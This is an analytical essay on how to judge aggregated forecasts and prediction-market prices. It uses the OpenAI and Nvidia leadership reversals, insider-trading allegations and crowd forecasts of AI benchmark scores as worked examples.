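The same five forecasts can give anything from 0.1% to 5.3%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Most of the mean comes from the person who said 20%, and it would hardly change if the lowest forecast were a hundred times lower. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest forecasts, so a careless entry of 0.001% can distort it, and so can entry limits. If nobody could enter less than 1%, it would rise from 1.4% to 2.6%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, so on Metaculus the 20% forecaster could say 60% without changing the published number.

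In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. But many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median discards high forecasts, so it will seem accurate on such questions until one of the events occurs.

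### When extremizing helps

The case for extremizing is that when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, each adjusts only for their own, so the average doesn't reflect all of it. Suppose the base rate of an event is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Two forecasters each know a different, independent fact that cuts the odds to a third. Each arrives at odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6%, and any average of the two is also 3.6%. Someone who knew both facts would reach 1 to 81, or 1.2%. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by 1.33 gives the same answer.

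If both forecasters had read the same article, 3.6% would already be correct, and extremizing would reduce it to a third of the correct value. Forecasters on public AI questions rely largely on the same news stories, so this is probably common.

The problem is worse for rare events, because extremizing can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and two forecasters each know one of two independent facts that triple the odds. Each forecaster says 2.9%, but the facts together imply 8.3%. Extremizing moves forecasts away from 50%, as if the forecasters had started there, so it lowers the 2.9% further, even though their evidence had raised their estimates from 1%. A better method would move the forecast away from the base rate, which here means raising it, but the result would then depend on having a good base rate.

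The track record gives little support for strong extremizing on any-time questions. Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts were slightly too close to 50% on fixed-date questions. On any-time questions, the slope was a little below 1 and the main error was that forecasts were too high, including those above 50%, which extremizing would raise further.

It can also hide a minority that knows something. In the example with five forecasters, suppose a reader thinks that only one of them understands the situation and that each is equally likely to be that one. The right probability is then the mean, 5.3%, and the extremized geometric mean of 0.18% is about thirty times too low. This assumption is much more reasonable when one forecaster follows the relevant ministry closely and the others don't than when the question is about next month's scheduled product launch.

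The platform may not show why someone forecast 20%, because forecasters in a competition lose their advantage by explaining their forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* found that most of Metaculus' ten highest-ranked forecasters at the time had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. If the site shows the spread of forecasts and they form two separate clusters, that is a good reason to report a probability for each cluster instead of the aggregate.

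### Asking people for very small probabilities

The format of a question can change people's estimate of a small probability far more than any of these rules do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

A follow-up survey asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin flip, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

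The survey changed the format and added the examples together, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. Testing the "1 in X" format without examples, and percentages with them, would separate their effects. The low answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since a person who has just read about 1 in 10 million may pick a number nearby. Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible than the public, but an effect this large could shrink a thousandfold and still matter. The institute has since listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research aims, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

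Nobody knows the true probability of a rare event in the real world. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds, though they tested 24 AI models and no people. They paused an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, gave the models a written report on the city, and then ran the game forward 1,000 times to find out how often each event happened. On 940 questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, the true average was 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and all 24 would have scored better by answering 5% every time. More capable models overestimated less.

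This doesn't mean that a model's 8% is usually too high, because Lee and colleagues chose the questions by their true probability. Anyone with imperfect knowledge will overestimate events chosen for being rare. If half of all questions have a true chance of 1% and half have 9%, a forecaster who can't tell them apart and always says 5% is perfectly calibrated, but appears to exaggerate fivefold on the 1% questions. Results from a second game, a free version of Civilization, fit this explanation. The models also overestimated rare events in that game, and on events with a true chance of 95% or more, every model did worse than it would have by always answering 50%.

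The models made the opposite error when Lee and colleagues asked for percentiles of a quantity in the same game. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, so the models had underestimated how large the quantities could grow. The models also underestimated real measles records in US states, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded their 75th percentile 82% of the time. A reader who asks a model about a surprising benchmark score could therefore get a probability that is too high when asking for the chance of that score, and a range that is too narrow when asking for percentiles.

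*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two formats with 1,147 people over five surveys. It mainly examined how well each format measures a person's forecasting skill, rather than whether a stated 0.5% is accurate. Until someone tests that accuracy with experienced forecasters, a forecast of 0.5% on Metaculus is best read as "probably below 2%". The difference between 0.5% and 0.1% may reflect the entry format more than anyone's knowledge of the event.

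## Judging prices on leadership reversals

Twice in three years, the head of a leading AI company lost the job and regained it within two weeks. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and within five days agreed to take him back. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on November 12, 2026, and returned on November 23. People bet on these events at the time, and some of the prices look badly wrong in hindsight. But both cases are famous because they were surprising, so judging the prices fairly also requires looking at contracts on leaders who stayed and candidates who lost.

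### OpenAI in November 2023

At least one market on Altman's job was open before the board fired him. It had been on Manifold since September, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), its probability held steady until the day he was fired and then collapsed. An embedded copy of the chart seemed to show a slow decline from October, as if some traders had sensed trouble, but the blog's author thought this slope was a display bug.

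Polymarket's contracts on the affair appeared over the following weekend. The largest was on whether Altman would be back as chief executive by the end of the year. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* reports that its price fell to 10 cents on Sunday, when news broke that OpenAI had given the job to Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

A day later the price was 55 cents. In between, most of OpenAI's employees had demanded that directors resign, and Bloomberg had reported talks on bringing Altman back. The price rose unevenly. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* describes a low of 18 cents around midday on Monday, a recovery to 50, and an afternoon between 48 and 53. Traders had bet only $210,579 on the contract by then.

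A separate contract on Shear being chief executive at the end of that week traded at 68 cents. The two prices add up to more than 100 cents (123) because both outcomes could happen, since Altman had until the end of December to return. The prices are consistent if traders saw at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would come back later.

Kalshi's traders were more confident. Their contract on Altman stayed near 60 cents from Monday evening to Tuesday morning, reached 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon and closed at 76, hours before OpenAI announced his return. Kalshi wrote afterward that its traders had considered the return "already a foregone conclusion". That overstates their confidence, since a price of 60 cents implies a 40% chance that he would stay out.

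### Nvidia in November 2026

On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a business executive whom US intelligence officials had reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Nvidia announced an investigation, and Kalshi and Polymarket quickly offered bets on his future. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*, reported that Polymarket traders on Monday gave a 16% chance that his exit would be announced by the end of the year.

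On Wednesday, new reports alleged a second affair, with an Nvidia employee. He resigned on Thursday. *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that trading in the Polymarket contract on his exit had by then grown from about $305,000 to more than $22.5 million. Most of the trading therefore took place after the contract was priced at 16%.

Traders then bet on who would succeed him and whether he would return. The table lists dated prices for his exit and his return, all from Polymarket except the last.

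| Date | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Exit announced by December 31 | 16% |
| November 9 | Exit announced by March 31, 2027 | 22% |
| November 14 | Huang rejoins by November 30 | 5.8% |
| November 14 | Huang rejoins by December 31 | 10.8% |
| November 22, evening | Huang is the next chief executive | 11% |
| November 23, about 2 a.m. | Huang rejoins by November 30 | 3% |
| November 23, about 2 a.m. | Huang rejoins by December 31 | 10% |
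| November 23, early morning | Huang is the next chief executive | 19% |
| November 23, before the news | Huang is the next chief executive (Kalshi) | 17% |

The most quoted figure, 11% on Sunday evening, comes from *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A few hours before the announcement, prices ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the contract's wording and deadline, so anyone who says the market was wrong about Huang's return has to specify which contract they mean.

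The contract for a return by November 30 fell from 5.8% to 3% in nine days. At a constant hazard rate, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 2.8%, so its traders seem to have learned almost nothing, on balance. That is surprising because President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement on Sunday night. The contract was priced at 3 cents several hours after his post, which is probably the best evidence of a pricing error in either case because it suggests that the price was slow to reflect public information. The price of the next-chief-executive contract did rise overnight.

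### What 16% implied about the next three days

On November 9 there were 52 days left in the year, so a 16% price implies a constant hazard rate of

h = 1 − 0.84^(1/52), or about 0.33% a day.

At that rate, the chance that Huang would leave within three days was about 1%. This figure is a misleading measure of how unlikely his resignation was, because nobody chose the three-day window in advance. If he had left on the twentieth day, the same calculation would have given 6.5%, and a buyer of the contract would have been paid the same dollar. Traders had actually forecast a 16% chance that he would leave by the end of the year.

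A constant rate was also the wrong model, because the prices show that traders thought an early exit was more likely. Polymarket gave a 16% chance of an exit by December 31 and 22% by March 31. If Huang stayed until January, the implied chance that he would leave in the next three months was therefore 6/84, or about 7%. That is 0.08% a day, a quarter of the earlier rate.

They had good reason to, because a board investigation concentrates risk around events such as an interview, a report or a vote. The same 16% would have implied a 3.7% chance of an exit within three days if traders had expected all of the risk to be spread evenly over the first two weeks, but nearly 16% if they had expected a decision that Thursday.

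During an investigation, the chance that a leader leaves also depends on what becomes public. Suppose traders saw a 10% chance of further serious allegations, which would have a 90% chance of forcing Huang out by the end of the year, and otherwise gave him about an 8% chance of leaving by then. The overall probability is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08, or about 16%. If the allegations arrive, the correct price rises to 90%, even though 16% was correct the day before.

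Contracts with later deadlines are often mispriced when traders pay little attention to how the risk changes over time. On Kalshi, the chance of an exit was 33% before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029. For someone still in the job at the start of each period, these prices imply a 28% chance of leaving in the second half of 2027 but only a 4% chance in all of 2028. The risk of a scandal could not plausibly fall that sharply. When prices follow a pattern like this, the later ones deserve little trust.

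The resignation is real evidence that 16% was too low, but it is far from proof. Someone who had thought 16% and 40% equally likely to be the right figure should have moved to about 71% in favor of 40% after the resignation. Chief executives at Intel in 2018, McDonald's in 2019, BP in 2023 and Nestlé in 2025 all lost their jobs over relationships with colleagues, which suggests that boards treat such cases harshly. But people remember those cases because the executives left, and investigations that clear someone make less news. Until the Wednesday, the allegations against Huang also didn't involve an employee.

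### How often chief executives leave

The rate at which companies change chief executives in ordinary years is a better starting point than either scandal. Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton found in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (2012) that 15.8% of large US companies did so each year from 1992 to 2007, counting takeovers and bankruptcies. Most of these departures are retirements or planned handovers. Researchers who try to count only dismissals usually estimate that about 2% to 3% of companies fire their chief executive each year, but they partly have to guess which departures were dismissals because boards often describe a firing as a resignation.

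| Period | Any departure, at 16% a year | Dismissal, at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52 days | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Three months | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| One year | 16% | 3% |

Polymarket's 16% for Huang was thus more than six times the ordinary rate for a 52-day period. Traders had clearly reacted to the news, but we don't know whether they reacted enough.

AI companies differ from the large companies in that study. Many are still run by founders, who tend to be hard to remove, as OpenAI's board found when about 700 employees threatened to follow Altman out. But heads of AI start-ups sometimes leave because a larger company recruits them. Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft in 2024, and Alexandr Wang left Scale AI for Meta in 2025. Such moves are sudden and have little to do with scandal or poor results, so dismissal rates don't include them.

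For a lab with no sign of trouble, an 8-cent price on a departure within three months is about twice the ordinary rate. Correcting only for the past overpricing of longshots would lower it to about 6.5%. Without a specific reason for the higher price, such as a pending vote or takeover talks, a probability between 4% and 6.5% is more sensible. For a dismissal alone, even 2 cents would be high.

A contract's wording can matter more than any of this. A Polymarket contract on whether Altman will leave OpenAI before 2027 resolves Yes if he stops serving as chief executive "for any length of time", or as soon as his resignation or firing is announced, whatever the effective date. A repeat of his five-day dismissal in 2023 would therefore pay in full. Someone estimating the chance that Altman won't be running OpenAI next year should put it below the contract's price.

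### Contracts on departures that didn't happen

Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks market prices, listed that contract at 23 cents on May 18, 2026. At the ordinary turnover rate, the chance of a departure in the remaining 227 days would be about 10%. The few active traders saw more than twice that risk. Only $11.89 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer was 5 cents.

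Altman was still in the job in early December. If the risk had stayed constant since May, the right price with 26 days to go would be about 3 cents. The contract is therefore likely to resolve No, but a correctly priced 23-cent contract also resolves No about three times in four.

OpenAI's crisis also produced contracts on events that didn't happen. On the morning after Altman's return, Kalshi's traders were paying up to 17 cents for contracts that Adam D'Angelo, a director who had voted to remove Altman, would leave the board. The company had already announced that D'Angelo would stay, and he did. The price looks too high even without hindsight, unless the traders doubted the announcement. They correctly expected three other directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, to leave.

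The next table lists contracts on the two famous returns alongside others from the same weeks. The prices come from both exchanges and from different days.

| Event | Price in cents | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman back at OpenAI by the end of 2023 | 10 | Yes |
| Altman announces a new company by November 24, 2023 | 24 | No |
| Criminal charge against Altman by November 30, 2023 | 1 | No |
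| D'Angelo leaves OpenAI's board | 17 | No |
| Huang's exit announced by the end of 2026 | 16 | Yes |
| Ian Buck is Nvidia's next chief executive | 37 | No |
| Colette Kress is Nvidia's next chief executive | 19 | No |
| Rene Haas is Nvidia's next chief executive | 9 | No |
| Huang is Nvidia's next chief executive | 11 | Yes |

The prices add up to $1.44, so the crowd expected one or two of these events, and three happened. If the nine contracts were independent and correctly priced, three or more would happen about one time in six. They aren't independent, because only one person could become Nvidia's next chief executive and all nine depend on two crises. Both crises are on the list because they ended surprisingly. So the count gives no firm reason to think that prices in leadership contracts are too low.

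Contracts on who will leave first need particular care. On November 6, 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a 31% chance of being the next to leave Trump's Cabinet, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles 24% and Secretary of State Marco Rubio 8%. *Prediction markets had a great election night* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the chance of no departure before 2027 at 27%. At most one of the three officials can be first, so at least two of those contracts must lose, even if the prices are accurate. If Hegseth left in November and Rubio in December, traders who bet on Rubio would still lose. If the 8% price is right, Rubio's chance of leaving at all is at least 8%.

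One contract from the Nvidia affair is still open. In early December, traders put the chance that Huang would be out again by the end of 2027 at about 50%, roughly three times the 17% expected from ordinary turnover. He faces scrutiny in Congress, so some increase over 17% is reasonable.

### Do prices move too much?

Some observers take large price swings, such as a jump from 10 cents to 55 in a day, as a sign that traders overreact. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test for overreaction in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Their test uses the whole path of a probability instead of comparing a single price with the outcome.

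The test adds up the squared changes along the path, which gives its movement:

M = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_(T−1))².

It compares this with the uncertainty at the start, p₀(1 − p₀), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the probabilities are correct, the two are equal on average.

A correct price has no predictable trend, so today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices. The average squared daily change therefore equals the average daily increase in p². These increases add up to the last value of p² minus the first. The last price is either 0 or 1, so its square equals the price itself, which averages p₀. The squared changes therefore add up, on average, to p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀).

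If the price on Altman's return went from 0.10 to 0.55 to 1.00, its movement was 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. The initial uncertainty was 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the price moved 4.5 times as much as it should on average.

One path can't show that traders overreacted, because the equality holds only on average across all the paths that might have followed. Suppose a correctly priced 10-cent contract goes straight to its final value. One time in ten it jumps to $1, with a movement of 0.81, and nine times in ten it drops to zero, with a movement of 0.01. The average is 0.09, as the equality requires, but neither outcome is close to it. A 10-cent contract that ends in Yes can keep its movement down to 0.09 only by climbing in at least nine steps, and if it takes exactly nine, each must be 10 cents. Nearly every surprise will therefore fail the test when judged alone. Balancing the excess movement from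 Altman's path takes about four 10-cent contracts that drop straight to zero.

The result also depends on where the price starts. On Kalshi, the price of the same event went from 60 cents to 88, back to 76 and then to $1. That is a movement of 0.15 against an initial uncertainty of 0.24, so Kalshi's traders would seem to have reacted too little, the opposite of the result on the other exchange.

Thin trading adds price movement that doesn't reflect changes in belief. If trades alternate between a bid and an offer 5 cents apart, each switch adds 0.0025 (0.05 squared) to the movement measure, and 36 switches add 0.09. On a contract like the one on Altman's exit in 2026, a tester should use the midpoint of the bid and offer, recorded at times fixed in advance.

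For events that arrive in one step, the test adds little to a simple count of outcomes. If a 10-cent contract always jumps straight to its end, and the event really happens with probability q, the average movement is

0.01 + 0.80q.

At q = 5%, the expected movement is 0.05, so prices that are too high produce too little movement. At q = 20% it is 0.17, which is too much. But a tester can also estimate q by counting how often the events happen, and the movement test needs just as many contracts. With forty independent contracts, the average movement would have a standard error of about 0.04, nearly half of the 0.09 it should equal. The test is more useful for contracts whose prices swing over a long period before they resolve, because it can reveal overreaction even if the final outcomes match the opening prices.

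### Trading by people who know

A small group of people knows about a leadership decision or public statement before it is announced, and any of them can trade on that knowledge. On May 20, 2023, a Manifold market opened at 50% on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders with no evidence of a statement soon pushed the price down to 10%. The Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, signed by Altman and other heads of AI labs.

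Then people with inside information began to buy. One had seen the statement's text, signatories and release date a week in advance, and told two others. The Center for AI Safety privately asked the market's creator to delete it, but the attempts to hide it attracted more attention. Other traders suspected that insiders were buying, yet the price hovered around 50% for days, partly because some of the informed buyers had agreed not to push it above 55% so that they could keep buying at a low price. A leading forecaster on the site was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but put the chance of publication by the end of May at only 55%, and lost play money betting on No when the statement came out on May 30.

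The news did leak into the market price, since it was five times what uninformed traders had thought reasonable. But the case also shows that insiders can know the answer for a week without the price getting near 100%. They profit from hiding what they know for as long as anyone will sell to them.

The clearest real-money case of alleged insider trading by an AI company's employee involves Google. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the engineer of making more than $1 million on Polymarket with inside information. The bets were on what people were searching for on Google, not on AI models or executives. The engineer asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Personnel contracts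 have also raised suspicion outside AI. ABC 10 News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) describes a handful of small bets under review in October.

Many bets on Huang's return were well timed. Verbalaitis (2026), in *'Suspicious' Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO's Return*, reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found 16 accounts that made more than $340,000 between them. All had been funded for less than a week and had bet only on Nvidia. One spent nearly $2,700 starting at about 2 a.m. on Monday and made a profit of roughly $47,000. Public Citizen's *Prediction Market Bets on Huang's Reinstatement at Nvidia Must Be Investigated* called for an inquiry. One of the bets it singled out, described in Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026), came from an account that had been idle for almost a year. The account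 staked about $18,000 that no successor would be announced by the end of the year and collected over $128,000.

None of this proves that anyone had inside information. Bubblemaps grouped the accounts by their trading patterns and found no payments linking them. Eleven of the accounts received their money early on Monday, after Trump's public post had given outsiders a good reason to buy at 3 cents. The five accounts funded on November 16 are harder to explain that way.

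Shalev (2026), in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return*, found that at 4:10 p.m. on Sunday, before the post, a buyer took 300,000 contracts in one second for $39,000, or 13 cents each. Nvidia's official filing dates the reinstatement to that same Sunday. Shalev concludes that only people close to Trump or the board could have known by then, but a trader who merely thought the chance was comfortably higher than 13% would also have had reason to buy at that price.

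Edwin Dorsey, a 28-year-old former hedge fund worker, says he profited by predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia (CBS News, *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia*, December 2026). *Edwin Dorsey Kalshi Nvidia Profits* (Haines, 2026) reports that he staked about $130,000 on the return and made $878,000 on it, plus $49,000 from betting against other candidates. Those figures imply that he paid an average of about 13 cents per contract on Huang's return. Dorsey says he relied on photographs from a corporate meeting about the ouster and on television interviews with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

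If his account is right, public evidence pointed to a higher probability than the price implied. One win is weak evidence of that. His profits of more than $2 million on Kalshi since late 2024 are stronger evidence, although nearly half came from this one affair. He has since bet almost $64,000 that Huang will stay through 2027, an outcome the market priced at 50%, though he admits that he is "not super, super confident".

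Some stories about insiders are false. After Huang's return, a claim spread that someone had made $312 million by betting on Nvidia just before it. Firms that track market data found no sign of such a trade, according to Raw Story's *Who made a 9,000 percent killing on Nvidia?* (2026).

### When the price doesn't move beforehand

Prices on Huang's return rose a little before the news. Shalev found that buyers put $517,036 into the Kalshi contract between Friday's close and 8:55 a.m. on Monday, and its price rose from about 11 to 17 cents. Some of that buying was a reaction to Trump's post. Even if all of it came from people who already knew the news, sellers met half a million dollars of buying and the crowd still thought a return unlikely. In the OpenAI case, the Manifold market showed no warning sign before the day of the dismissal.

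It is tempting to treat a quiet price as reassurance, on the theory that somebody would have leaked. How much reassurance it gives depends on how often insiders trade visibly. Suppose a contract on a chief executive's departure trades at 8 cents, and that insiders would have moved the price noticeably by now in 30% of the cases where a departure is coming. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, a quiet price lowers the probability to

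0.08 × 0.70 / (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92), or about 5.7%.

Even this cut is too large for most leadership contracts, because the 30% applies only if the decision already exists for insiders to know about. If a board will meet in secret next month but its members don't yet expect to hold a vote, they have nothing to leak. Other traders can also see the same quiet chart, so the price may already reflect the reassurance it offers. For a deadline months away, the right adjustment is close to zero.

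A lack of early movement doesn't show that the old price was wrong either. When the public learns everything at once, a correct price stays low until that moment and then jumps. The lack of movement does suggest that traders had no special knowledge of the company, or weren't using it, so their 8% was mostly an estimate of how often people in that position lose their jobs. A reader can check such an estimate against turnover rates without any inside knowledge.

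## Judging forecasts of benchmark scores and set milestones

A benchmark is a set of test problems on which developers compare AI models. Its top score is usually public, so someone forecasting next December's score can look at how fast it has risen. Forecasters have no such record for a particular chief executive's departure. Milestones such as a gold medal at a mathematics contest fall in between, because scores on related tests show roughly how close the models are.

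With this much information, crowds should forecast benchmarks well, but their record since 2021 is mixed. Their largest errors came from giving high scores too little probability, whereas the usual error in cheap contracts is overpricing.

### MATH and MMLU from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the top scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, competing for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

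| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH.

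Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% on the day the question resolved. If Google had published the result a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, so the first year is weak evidence of a consistent bias. But the forecasters still badly underestimated how far one model could move the record.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares how well several crowds predicted the following year's results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecasts Steinhardt had published in July 2022, and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

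Hypermind's software may have contributed to the forecasting errors. One participant recalled that the first year's version limited how wide a forecast could be, and that it displayed current scores, which probably anchored less informed people to low numbers.

### Benchmarks and other signs of progress

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed a broader set of 111 questions, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, counts of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved.

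For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the actual value fell in the crowd's final distribution. Across all questions, these percentiles were spread evenly enough to be consistent with an unbiased crowd. But within categories, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also overestimated the economic indicators, though by too little to rule out chance.

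Crowds therefore do not always underestimate AI. Prieto doubts that some of the indicators they overestimated measure AI progress at all. One was a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Paper counts over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than real growth. But these questions are still evidence about the forecasters, because they could read what each one measured.

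The crowd did only a little better than chance. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site that asked for a quantity. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. When a forecast was too high, the actual value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and 50th.

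Surveys about set milestones show a similar split. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach each of a long list of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, game playing and robotics then advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming advanced faster. In a second survey in mid-2022, researchers thought that some milestones, such as writing an essay for a high-school history class, were years away, but models reached them within months.

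### The XPT's short-run results

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussions, in which specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 asked about AI test results, including results on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the resulting logarithmic penalty.

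| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |

For the Olympiad, the penalties are −ln(0.023) = 3.77 and −ln(0.086) = 2.45. A forecast of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.69.

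The superforecasters' extra penalty of 1.32 is large, but twenty similar questions on which the event didn't happen would have offset it. On each of those, forecasting 2.3% instead of 8.6% lowers the penalty by about 0.067.

The Olympiad result is also less representative than it looks, because the question was about the year AI would first win gold and could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won by then. The benchmark questions are better evidence because they were about scores by a fixed date and would have resolved however the models performed.

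All four outcomes also reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The estimates below assume that each percentage is the chance of a result at least this good. If the superforecasters were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, so that Olympiad gold never came without the other three, it would be 2.3%. Even that is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress. For the experts, the same calculation gives between 0.2% and 8.6%, which is weaker evidence of the same error.

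A low probability from 2022 doesn't show what crowds thought later. On Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at 45% at one point.

But the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

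The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI scores may therefore reflect optimism as well as knowledge. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

### A crowd that came close on 2025

The best results come from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the answers. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which are ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

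| Question | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
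| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. Among the benchmarks, only the Cybench median was far off. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters didn't extrapolate Cybench's past scores. Many also thought that labs would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

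Nearly three-quarters of this unusual crowd claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A general forecasting platform may not do as well. But participants who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

Forecasts outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The companies' annualized revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple. Participants also overestimated public concern. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

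The survey also included set milestones, defined by the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. If the three were independent and the forecasts correct, this would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is only mild evidence that participants underestimated the chances. A fourth question, on persuasion, went unresolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which is an added risk when a company judges its own milestones.

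### Forecasts that models overtook in 2026

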